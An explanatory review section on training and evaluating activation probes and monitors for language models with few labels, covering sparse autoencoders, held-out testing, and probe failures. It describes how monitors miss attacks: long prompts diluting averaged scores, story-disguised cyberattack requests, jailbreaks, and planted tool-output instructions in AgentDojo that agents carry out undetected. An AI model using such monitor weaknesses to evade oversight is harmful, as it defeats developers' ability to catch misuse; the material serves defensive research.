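A simple model of the class-mean probe predicts this pattern. Suppose activations vary independently in D directions, with variance 1 in each, and the true class means are a distance m apart. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the gap between the classes' average scores on new cases, in standard deviations, is approximately

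m² / √(m² + D(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)).

The term with D is the noise in the estimated means. The table uses D = 200 and m = 4, for which the best possible AUC is 0.998. (These are illustrative values, not estimates from the study.)

| Positives | AUC, equal number of negatives | AUC, 1,750 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

Unlimited negatives would remove the 1/n₋ term but leave the 1/n₊ term, so the noise would be the same as in a balanced set with twice as many positives. That is the most that adding ordinary conversations can help a class-mean probe in this model. Other probes could gain more, because negatives can also be used to identify directions that vary for irrelevant reasons.

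### How far to trust the gains

Adding negatives also weakened the penalty relative to the average loss, because the software that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for the linear probes sets the penalty's strength relative to the total loss. The examples' weights add up to 2 with one positive and one negative, and to 1,751 with one positive and 1,750 negatives, so the same setting gives a penalty about 875 times weaker relative to the average loss. Some of the gain may therefore come from weaker shrinkage, or the gain might have been larger with a better penalty.

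They also ran tests in which they chose the penalty by cross-validation, but they tuned it on a separate pool of examples that they did not count among the positives, so someone with only three positives couldn't do the same.

Selecting the five best probes is another problem, because the study had no validation set for its main results. The probes were presumably picked by their test scores, and a developer with three positives cannot know which five to pick. The averages over ten draws also do not show how much the results depend on which positives a developer has.

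The tasks were fairly easy too. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly when asked, since they wanted to test whether probes could find something the model already knew. But simply asking the model would then have given perfect results on the same test emails. They acknowledge that spam is a relatively simple concept for modern models and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on novel, complex misalignment. The results on text messages are a further warning, because even a modest distribution shift removed most of the benefit. (The next section covers monitors tested on real conversations.)

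Equal class weights may not matter much. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tried them for probes that detect harmful content in imbalanced data. The weights raised AUC by 0.004 in one of four comparisons and lowered it by 0.002 to 0.021 in the others. Weighting mostly moves the probe's threshold, which doesn't affect AUC. However, those datasets had more than a handful of positives. With a fixed ridge penalty, a single unweighted positive would have little influence on the probe's weights.

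### Synthetic positives

If positive examples are scarce, a language model can write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked it for new ones that were realistic and different in structure. Their program rejected any batch that contained exact duplicates.

For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives in this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Making the set ten or twenty times as large reduced performance, especially when there were very few real emails to start from.

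The best factor was small, though the paper gives it as two in the text and three in a figure caption. Both may be right, because the text refers to the five best probes and the caption to the average of all 13.

More synthetic emails can hurt because they repeat the same bias. Suppose GPT-4o-mini's spam is always a little more polished than real spam. When half the positives are synthetic, the estimated class mean moves halfway towards the polished style. At twenty times the original number, 95% of the positives are synthetic, and the mean moves almost all the way. Variance doesn't fall correspondingly, since all the new emails come from the same few originals and share their peculiarities. People who reviewed the generated emails found that some were very similar to one another.

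The cosine-similarity probes, which depend directly on the class means, deteriorated most. Linear probes improved moderately, then levelled off. Probes on autoencoder features kept improving even at twenty times the original number. On text messages, three to five times the original number tended to help.

Anyone can check whether a synthetic example of spam is realistic, but people may not know what a realistic example of a new form of deception looks like. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that the misaligned system might be the only one able to generate examples, and that its examples would be hard to verify.

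### Larger models

Tyagi and Heimersheim also repeated the spam test on Qwen3 models of different sizes, starting at 0.6 billion parameters. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, and the differences were clearest with one to ten positives. But on text messages, some probes did better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the 4-billion one.

This is mildly surprising, because larger models have more activations per token, which give a probe more ways to overfit. But larger models probably also separate the classes more widely. In the formula above, with three positives and 1,750 negatives, widening the gap between class means from 4 to 5 raises the AUC from 0.89 to 0.97. That would outweigh a moderate increase in the number of directions. The study probed only one layer per model, so some of the irregularity may come from the choice of layer.

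### Sparse autoencoders

Another way to reduce overfitting is to describe the activations using features that match human concepts. If one feature represents spam, training a spam probe only requires finding that feature instead of fitting thousands of weights.

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such features from unlabelled text. It turns a list of activations a into a much longer list of features f, called latents, and then reconstructs the activations from them:

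f = ReLU(W₁(a − b) + c), reconstruction = W₂f + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most latents at zero. Some versions penalise active latents, and others keep only a fixed number of the largest. The autoencoder that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for Gemma had 16,384 latents, of which about 408 were active at a time.

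Sparsity should help when labels are few. If latents were active independently and equally often, nearly 400 of them would be active on one positive email and inactive on one negative email by chance. With five of each, the expected number matching all ten labels by chance would be about 0.0001, so a latent that did match them all would very likely be related to the label.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes/no datasets, mostly using Gemma-2-9b. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and basketball players. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to them.

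They compared these probes with five methods that used the activations directly: ridge-penalised logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network.

### Choosing a method by validation score

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who tries several methods, picks the one with the highest validation AUC, and only then looks at the test AUC. They ran this once with the five ordinary methods and once with autoencoder probes added, so any difference in test AUC measures how much the new probes would help that researcher. Comparing the best autoencoder probe with the best alternative on the test data instead would have favoured whichever group had more chances to score well by luck.

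How they validated depended on the number of labels:

- With two or three examples, they used the training AUC.
- With 4 to 12, they left out every possible pair in turn.
- With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation.
- With more than 128, they set aside a fifth of the data.

With the smallest training sets, validation can hardly distinguish between methods. Any method that separates two or three training examples has a perfect training AUC. With five positives and five negatives, AUC depends on only 25 positive-negative pairs, each ordered correctly or not, and the results are far from independent because the pairs share examples. When selection is this noisy, adding more candidates can lower the expected test score. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may put autoencoder probes at a disadvantage for this reason. But autoencoder probes also had a lower average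 test AUC than ordinary probes in a direct comparison, so the procedure can't fully explain their worse performance.

### No average gain

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the simulated researcher chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. This is unsurprising with so many labels, so the harder conditions were a fairer test of autoencoder probes.

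| Condition | Range tested | Effect of autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | No meaningful average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of labels flipped | Worse than ridge-penalised logistic regression on average |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts | Often worse than ridge-penalised logistic regression |

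In the last two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one autoencoder probe directly with ridge-penalised logistic regression, because validation data would have been misleading. Its labels would also have been wrong, or its texts would have been unlike those in the test.

Autoencoder probes sometimes won on individual datasets, and the simulated researcher chose them on up to 40 datasets in some conditions. An average gain of zero could include useful gains on some tasks and losses on others, but the validation scores didn't reliably identify which tasks would gain.

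An earlier Anthropic study of a single dataset found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. It combined information from all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they combined tokens as well, on 60 datasets, autoencoder probes beat a last-token baseline 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The win rate fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a learned way of combining tokens, so much of the apparent benefit came from reading more of the text.

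### The same gap when the true features are known

Nobody knows which features a real language model uses, so poor results could mean that its concepts don't correspond to linear directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, removed this uncertainty by making artificial activations from known features. Their main dataset represents 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and some are active only when a broader feature is, as a "golden retriever" feature would be active only when a "dog" feature is.

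They trained several kinds of autoencoder on this data and measured how well each latent detected the feature it matched best. Their metric was F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positives that are caught. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features.

The gap therefore doesn't require an unusual representation. These autoencoders were deliberately given only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because real autoencoders are probably also too small. A shortage of latents makes an autoencoder more likely to merge features that often occur together. Strengthening the correlations between features improved the reconstruction but slightly lowered F1.

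This comparison tests the latents, not learning from few labels. The logistic regressions used labels for each feature, while the autoencoders used none and the researchers matched each latent to a feature afterwards. It shows that describing activations with the latents loses information, which no choice of penalty in the final probe can restore.

### Why readable features didn't restrict the probe usefully

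Autoencoder features can add a lot of bias, which may outweigh the reduction in variance. If four latents contribute equally to a concept and their noise is independent, a probe that uses all four might have an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.92 for a probe that uses only one.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a latent that appears to represent the phrase "living room" on a dataset of texts labelled by whether they contain that phrase. On its own, the latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the test texts into French. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A person reading its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have had little reason to expect this.

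The researchers also tried removing latents that looked irrelevant. They had a language model rank eight latents by their descriptions and kept only the top few. On two shifted datasets, keeping just one latent raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents weren't the main problem.

The reduction in variance may also be smaller than the coincidence calculation suggests. Five spam emails also share traits such as greetings, links and capital letters, and latents for those traits can match all the labels too. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent that responded to full stops had an AUC of 0.82, because AI-written examples more often ended with one. A sparse description makes coincidences rarer, but a probe can still pick up nuisance features that are correlated with the label in the dataset.

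The ordinary probes were already heavily regularised. Ridge and class-mean probes spread weight over many activations, which suits a concept that a language model represents in many small parts. An L1 penalty on latents relies on the concept being concentrated in a few of them. When it isn't, a probe on the original activations does better, even with few labels.

### What the result leaves open

Kantamneni and colleagues tested only particular autoencoders and models, so better autoencoders might eventually help. They also compared eight designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that wasn't statistically significant. But the researchers suggest that even a perfect list of a model's features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probes.

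One of the researchers' own examples shows when a strong restriction can help. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. When the researchers treated the language models' verdicts as the truth, a single autoencoder latent for ungrammatical text was about as accurate overall as logistic regression, and considerably more accurate on the disputed sentences. A probe with one feature has little capacity to learn labelling errors. However, logistic regression also helped the researchers find mislabelled sentences, so the autoencoder wasn't essential.

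The experiments also used labels to select the latents. A developer with one confirmed case of deception could instead read the descriptions of the latents active on it and choose a plausible one by hand. This would add knowledge that the labels don't contain, as fixing the sign of a weight does. The living-room latent shows the risk of this approach, so the developer would need to test the chosen latent on other languages and styles before relying on it. The developer can make ordinary examples for those tests, but would still need more confirmed cases to check that the latent catches real deception.

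## Measuring generalisation with few human judgements

Labels used for training can't also give an honest test of the result, so a developer with few labels has even fewer left for testing. Suppose a reward model picks the human's choice in 40 of 50 held-out comparisons. Its measured accuracy is 80%, but another 50 comparisons would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, has the end points

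[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of test cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from 67% to 89%. A reward model at the bottom of that range makes three times as many mistakes as one at the top.

The middle of the interval is 78%, because the formula in effect adds about two right answers and two wrong ones to the data. This slight shrinkage towards 50% matters most when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If a probe catches all of ten confirmed cases, the simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while Wilson's formula gives 72% to 100%.

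Many of the regularisers in earlier sections improved accuracy by only a few points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 84%, a developer needs about 1,440 test cases per method if the methods are tested on separate cases. Testing both on the same cases reduces the number needed, because only the cases that exactly one method gets right affect the measured difference. If those make up 10% of the cases, about 480 shared cases are enough. With 50 shared cases, one method might get 43 right and the other 40, with five cases favouring the first and two the second. If the methods were equally accurate, seven such cases would still split at least that unevenly 45% of the time.

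These figures also assume the cases are independent. If the 50 comparisons come from ten prompts with five each, and errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to only 50/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 23, independent comparisons. The interval then widens to 60–91%.

### Tuning and testing on the same labels

Cross-validation makes better use of 50 labels by testing on each of them in turn, but if people use its scores to choose between models, the highest score tends to overstate the chosen model's accuracy. The same happens when choosing among random seeds. If models trained with 20 different penalty strengths all have a true accuracy of 70%, the highest of their cross-validation scores will average about 75%, even with a correlation of 0.8 between the scores.

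It's fine to pick the penalty this way. The mistake is to report the winning score as the model's accuracy. Nested cross-validation separates the two jobs:

1. Split the 50 labels into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. On the other 40 labels, run an ordinary five-part cross-validation for every penalty and pick the best.
3. Refit with that penalty on all 40 labels, then test on the ten set aside.
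4. Repeat until each outer part has been the test set once, and pool the results.

With 20 penalties, this takes 505 fits instead of 100, which adds little compute for a linear probe but a lot for a large reward model. The five rounds may pick different penalties, so the pooled score measures the whole procedure, including its occasional poor choices of penalty. The score is slightly pessimistic because each scored model was trained on 40 labels instead of 50. To get the final model, the developer runs step 2 once more on all 50 labels.

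As with AutoMetrics, every step that uses the labels, including feature selection, belongs inside the cross-validation loop. Nested cross-validation does not reduce sampling error, so the result's confidence interval is still about as wide as the Wilson interval.

Kantamneni and colleagues avoided the same mistake by choosing probes on validation AUC before looking at the test AUC. In a larger example from Google DeepMind, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained from 100 random starting points for each probe design and kept the probe with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median starting point, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, and by only 0.003 for the typical design. The starting point that did best on the test data was often much better, but identifying it required the test labels.

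### Choosing what to hold out

A random split measures only how well the model predicts other labels from the same prompts and the same people. Keeping each prompt's labels on one side of the split, as InstructGPT's rankings required, tests the model on new prompts. Grouping the labels by annotator instead tests it on new people, as OpenAI did with held-out groups of contractors.

Holding out annotators and prompts at the same time leaves fewer labels for training and testing. Suppose every annotator judges every prompt, and a developer divides the annotators into five equal groups and the prompts into five equal groups. Each test uses one annotator group's labels on one prompt group, which make up 4% of the total. Training can use only the 64% that involve neither the held-out annotators nor the held-out prompts, and the remaining 32% go unused in that round.

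The split should match how people will use the model. An assistant that adapts to known users will have their earlier labels, so splitting by annotator would make the test harder than real use. A monitor for the general public will have no earlier labels from most of its users, so a random split would overstate its performance.

The same idea extends to whole datasets. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the developer trains on all the sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. The individual results matter more than the average, because a monitor can fail completely on one kind of conversation and still have a good mean. Six datasets provide only six observations of performance on a new source. Even if the model passes on all six, the Wilson interval for its chance of failing on a seventh reaches 39%. That calculation treats the six as a random sample of possible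 sources, which they never are.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Disagreement among annotators puts a ceiling on measured accuracy. Suppose that on every comparison, a share q of people prefer the same answer. A model that always predicts the majority view will match a randomly chosen person with probability q, and no model can do better. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability

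A = q² + (1 − q)².

Solving for q gives a ceiling of (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. For InstructGPT, A is about 0.73, which gives the earlier figure of 84%.

If some comparisons are closer than others, the formula overestimates the ceiling. Suppose half the comparisons in a test set divide people 95 to 5 and the other half 55 to 45. The true ceiling is 75%, but the average agreement between two people is 70.5%, from which the formula gives 82%. A developer who trusts that figure could spend months trying to gain seven points that no model can reach. Collecting several labels for each case in a sample would show how much the splits vary.

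Where there is a right answer and annotators merely slip, the effect is easier to correct. If a test label is wrong with probability e, independently of the model's mistakes, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

e + a(1 − 2e).

With e = 0.2, true accuracies of 90% and 80% become 74% and 68%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, and detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many cases as with perfect labels.

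For comparing two models on a fixed budget, one label each on many cases works better than three labels each on fewer, provided that new cases cost little compared with labels. Taking the majority of three labels per case cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. The developer then needs only 1.6 times as many cases as with perfect labels, but 4.8 times as many labels, because each case needs three.

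### Correcting a cheap score with a few human labels

An LLM judge or other automatic score can grade thousands of outputs for very little money, but it has biases. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference, which corrects the automatic score with human labels, to compare translation systems.

Suppose two systems each translate the same texts. People have judged L of the texts, and an automatic score covers those and U more. For each text, let Y be the first system's human rating minus the second's, and F the same difference in the automatic score. The estimated human difference is

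average Y on the labelled texts + λ × (average F on the unlabelled texts − average F on the labelled texts).

Suppose the first system scores 0.30 higher than the second in human ratings of the labelled texts. In the automatic scoring, its lead is 0.50 on those texts but only 0.40 on the rest, so the labelled sample apparently overstates its lead a little. With λ = 0.5, the estimated lead falls to 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.25.

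If the automatic score always overrates the first system by the same amount, that amount appears in both averages of F and cancels. The estimate is therefore right on average for any fixed λ, however biased the automatic score is, although a bad score doesn't help much.

The value of λ with the smallest variance is the covariance of Y and F, divided by (1 + L/U) times the variance of F. With that choice, the share of human labels saved is

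U/(L + U) × ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between Y and F. With a correlation of 0.6, 100 labelled texts and 900 unlabelled ones, this comes to 0.9 × 0.36, or 32%. The 100 labels are then worth 100/(1 − 0.324), or about 148.

The same arithmetic works for the accuracy of a reward model, with an LLM judge predicting which of its choices people will agree with. For the reward model that got 40 of 50 right, another 450 comparisons scored by a judge with a correlation of 0.6 would shrink the margin of error from about 11 points to about 9. This meaningfully reduces the number of human labels needed, but the margin is still too wide to detect small differences between regularisers.

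### Which scores save the most

A correlation of 0.6 is also optimistic. Gao and colleagues tested 25 to 35 automatic scores on each of six translation datasets from 2022 to 2024. The table gives the average saving across pairs of systems when unlabelled texts are plentiful. BLEU is an old measure that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The middle column shows the saving from whichever score had system averages that correlated most highly with the human averages.

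| Dataset | Best saving | Saving from the score that best matched system averages | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 15.5% | 13.6% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 10.1% | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 4.3% |

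Versions of MetricX and COMET, which are neural networks trained on earlier human ratings, saved the most labels. Even with these, 100 labels were only as useful as 110 to 123 labels without them. One reason is that the formula relies on the score to predict differences between two translations of the same text. Across all the scores, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.27 to 0.43 for single translations, depending on the dataset, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences.

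In all six datasets, the score that best matched the systems' human averages was not the one that saved the most labels. On Japanese to English, XLsim had the highest correlation with the human averages of 17 systems (0.987) but ranked nineteenth for labels saved. A score can put systems in the right order because its errors on single texts average out over a thousand of them. Those errors make it much less useful for explaining why people preferred one translation of a single text.

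Gao and colleagues checked the formula by repeatedly drawing small samples from the full data and counting how many labels each score saved. These counts correlated with the formula's predicted savings at 0.86 to 0.99.

Confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, an automatic judge built on a language model, were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. After correction with human labels, they contained it close to 95% of the time.

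The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled texts are independent draws from the same source. Developers often break this assumption for good reasons, for example by labelling the pairs that existing data cover worst, as earlier sections recommended. A test set made of such pairs would give a wrong correction unless the developer adjusted for how the pairs were chosen. The test set has to be a random sample, kept separate from the labels chosen for training.

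With very few labels, estimating λ also becomes a problem. The method is guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone only with the best λ, which the developer has to estimate. If the data are normally distributed, estimating it from 20 labels adds about 5% to the variance, so using a score with ρ² below about 0.056 gives a less precise estimate than human labels alone. BLEU would have fallen below that threshold on average in every dataset above.

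The usual significance test does not account for this extra uncertainty. In simulations with 20 labels and no true difference between the systems, it found a significant difference 7% to 12% of the time, although its nominal error rate was 5%. Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test instead. It randomly flips which system counts as the first on each text, recomputes the whole estimate including λ, and checks how often the shuffled results are as large as the real one. Its error rate stayed at about 5%, but it detects real differences less often and assumes the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

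Judging both systems on the same texts was simpler and gave a larger gain than anything in the table. It nearly always beat judging them on different texts. With human ratings alone, using different texts raised the variance by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. All these results come from translation, so the gains could be larger or smaller for chat answers or safety judgements.

### Testing a monitor on conversations unlike its training data

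More test cases or a better correction won't help if the test cases come from the wrong distribution. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using a probe that flags conversations in which an AI's answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice.

They trained it entirely on invented messages. GPT-4o first wrote descriptions of high- and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages to match, in various languages, tones and lengths. They used two steps because asking for the messages directly had produced examples whose stakes were obvious from particular words. For the same reason, they removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. They also removed messages whose stakes GPT-4o rated as ambiguous.

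The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The test data came from six outside datasets, most of them written by people, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The best design was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Its mean AUC on the development data was above 0.95, about the same as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and it used roughly a millionth of the compute.

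This is encouraging for anyone who has no real examples to train on, but the test was easier than real use. GPT-4o wrote the training messages and labelled the test conversations, so any quirk in how it applies "high-stakes" would count as correct in both. The researchers labelled a subset by hand and found high agreement. They also dropped the ambiguous conversations, which would be the hardest for a monitor to classify, and balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes.

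A few examples from the target setting helped a lot. McKenzie and colleagues took the probe trained on invented messages and trained it for 20 more passes on real ones, half of them high-stakes. Adding 32 real messages improved performance, and with more the probe overtook the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B itself. Training on the real messages alone worked much worse when there were few of them, and starting from the invented ones helped even with 256 real messages. This extra training works like the partial pooling described earlier, with the invented data as the population.

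Their comparison of designs also shows that the good designs performed similarly. The attention probe scored highest on the development data, but a simpler design scored slightly higher on the test data.

### Which shifts hurt the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google studied a harder case and got less reassuring results. The task was to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests closely resemble ordinary security work, which in turn resembles ordinary coding. The researchers made every test set differ from the training data in some way, and they left three kinds of attack out of training and validation: very long prompts, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), and attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

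The table shows the error rates of five probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary long requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
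| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The second and third rows amount to a leave-one-dataset-out test. The attention probe missed 1.3% of long attacks when its training data included long prompts, and 87.9% when it didn't. A developer who mixed all the data and split it at random would have seen something like the first figure, which doesn't measure how the probe handles a kind of prompt absent from its training data.

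The failure occurs because averaging dilutes the scores of a harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 10 per token and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 4.5, which clearly signals harm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length used in the test, the average is −1.00, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe can put more weight on the harmful passage, but that passage still has to outweigh all the other tokens.

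Taking the highest token scores solves this but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. In the fourth row, the probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long requests.

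The probe design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest of those averages. Averaging makes it harder for one stray token to trigger the probe, and using the highest average keeps the rest of a long document from diluting the result. On long prompts, this design did nearly as well as the probe trained on such prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. A design found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, did about equally well overall.

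No design solved the other shifts. The selected probe missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks, although the training data included that kind, and two fifths of the disguised ones. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both. (The paper's text claims that one version of the window probe outperforms all the language models, but its results give that version a weighted test error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

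The team set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on the validation data, with weights of 50 for flagging an ordinary request, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a harmless security question. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The ordinary requests in the validation data contained no coding, while those in the test data were all coding, so the test also measured whether the threshold worked on a different kind of request. The selected probe's threshold worked fairly well, flagging 0.7% of short ordinary requests.

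In bootstrap tests, the top designs were clearly better than the older ones and indistinguishable from each other. The tests resampled the random starting points, so they don't account for variation due to which examples ended up in the test set. That variation is considerable for some columns. The error rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of 61 conversations. The plain attention probe flagged two of them (3.3%, Wilson interval 1% to 11%), and the selected probe flagged seven (11.5%, Wilson interval 6% to 22%).

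### Why a high AUC can come with useless alarms

AUC equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, so a monitor that detects nothing at those rates can still have an AUC of 0.99. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high for a busy service.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they tested caught 55%. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, as in the earlier example, then out of 100,000 conversations the probe catches 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and wrongly flags 999 others, so 96% of its alarms are false. In the balanced test set, 98% of the probe's alarms at the same threshold would have been correct.

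This is why both groups of researchers recommend using a probe as a first filter. If a slower classifier checks each alarm, confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, 39 real alarms and 50 false ones remain. A human team could review that many. But the filter has to suit real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues forwarded the conversations whose scores were closest to the median, which lies between the two classes when half the cases are high-stakes. When only one in a thousand is high-stakes, the median falls among the ordinary conversations, so the same rule would forward those instead.

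In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026; not the Gao of the translation study) set thresholds for several monitors in advance and then checked them on test data. On a high-stakes benchmark that shares its name with McKenzie and colleagues' code, a monitor combining activations with visible text had an AUC of 0.957. At the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected 64% of cases.

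The result was starker on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, in which an AI agent reads tool output containing planted instructions and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out. Each case had ten attempts, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the case. One activation monitor had an AUC of 0.922 across attempts, but at its 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent went wrong. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to allow 10%.

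Ten attempts are a deliberately harsh test, and the study had only 38 cases instead of the 40 it had required in advance. But detecting none of the 38 still puts the detection rate below about 9%. Counting by case explains part of the gap. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one. The threshold must be much higher to bring that back to 5%, which removes the real detections along with the false ones. Long prompts caused the same problem for the Gemini probe that used the highest token scores.

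Setting a strict threshold also takes more harmless examples than one might expect. The safest choice based on m of them is the highest score among them. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold is α, the chance that all m examples score below it anyway is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than α, one needs

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

A rate of 5% requires 59 independent examples, 1% requires 299 and 0.1% requires 2,995. On a third benchmark, Gao had 23, which is too few even for 10%, so the procedure set no threshold. Ordinary conversations are plentiful, so most developers can meet these numbers. It's much harder to find enough confirmed bad cases to measure how many the threshold catches.

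### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the trained policy?

A reward model's equivalent of a false alarm is a high score for a bad answer, and training pushes the policy towards such answers. Benchmarks test reward models on fixed answers, mostly from other language models. Low error on those answers doesn't guarantee low regret, as with the Reacher arm. The choice of test cases also matters, since accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs predicts training results much better than accuracy on its easy ones.

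RewardBench 2, released by Malik and colleagues in 2025, is a harder test because the reward model usually has to pick the one good answer from four, so guessing scores about 25% instead of 50%. They found that scores on the benchmark tracked the results of best-of-n sampling well but were a weaker guide to reinforcement learning, where it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model. This makes sense because best-of-n sampling, much like the benchmark, selects from existing answers, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards new ones.

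Correlations between benchmark score and policy quality are hard to estimate precisely because each reward model supplies only one data point. With ten reward models, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.89. With 30, the interval is 0.31 to 0.79. Training 30 policies is a large project, so the evidence will probably remain limited.

A high correlation can also come mostly from the gap between poor and good reward models, which is obvious without a benchmark. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 across a wide field, and a developer has narrowed the choice to models whose scores have a third of the original spread. Under the usual assumptions of a linear relationship and constant scatter, the correlation among the remaining models is about 0.41. A benchmark can therefore rule out bad reward models but be little help in choosing among the remaining ones.

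When choosing between two trained policies, human labels are better used to compare the policies' own outputs. If people compare the two policies' answers to 100 prompts and prefer the first policy's answer 60 times, the Wilson interval for its win rate is 50% to 69%. This is only just enough to favour the first policy, but the comparison directly measures which policy people prefer. An LLM judge corrected by the same 100 labels could narrow the interval slightly.
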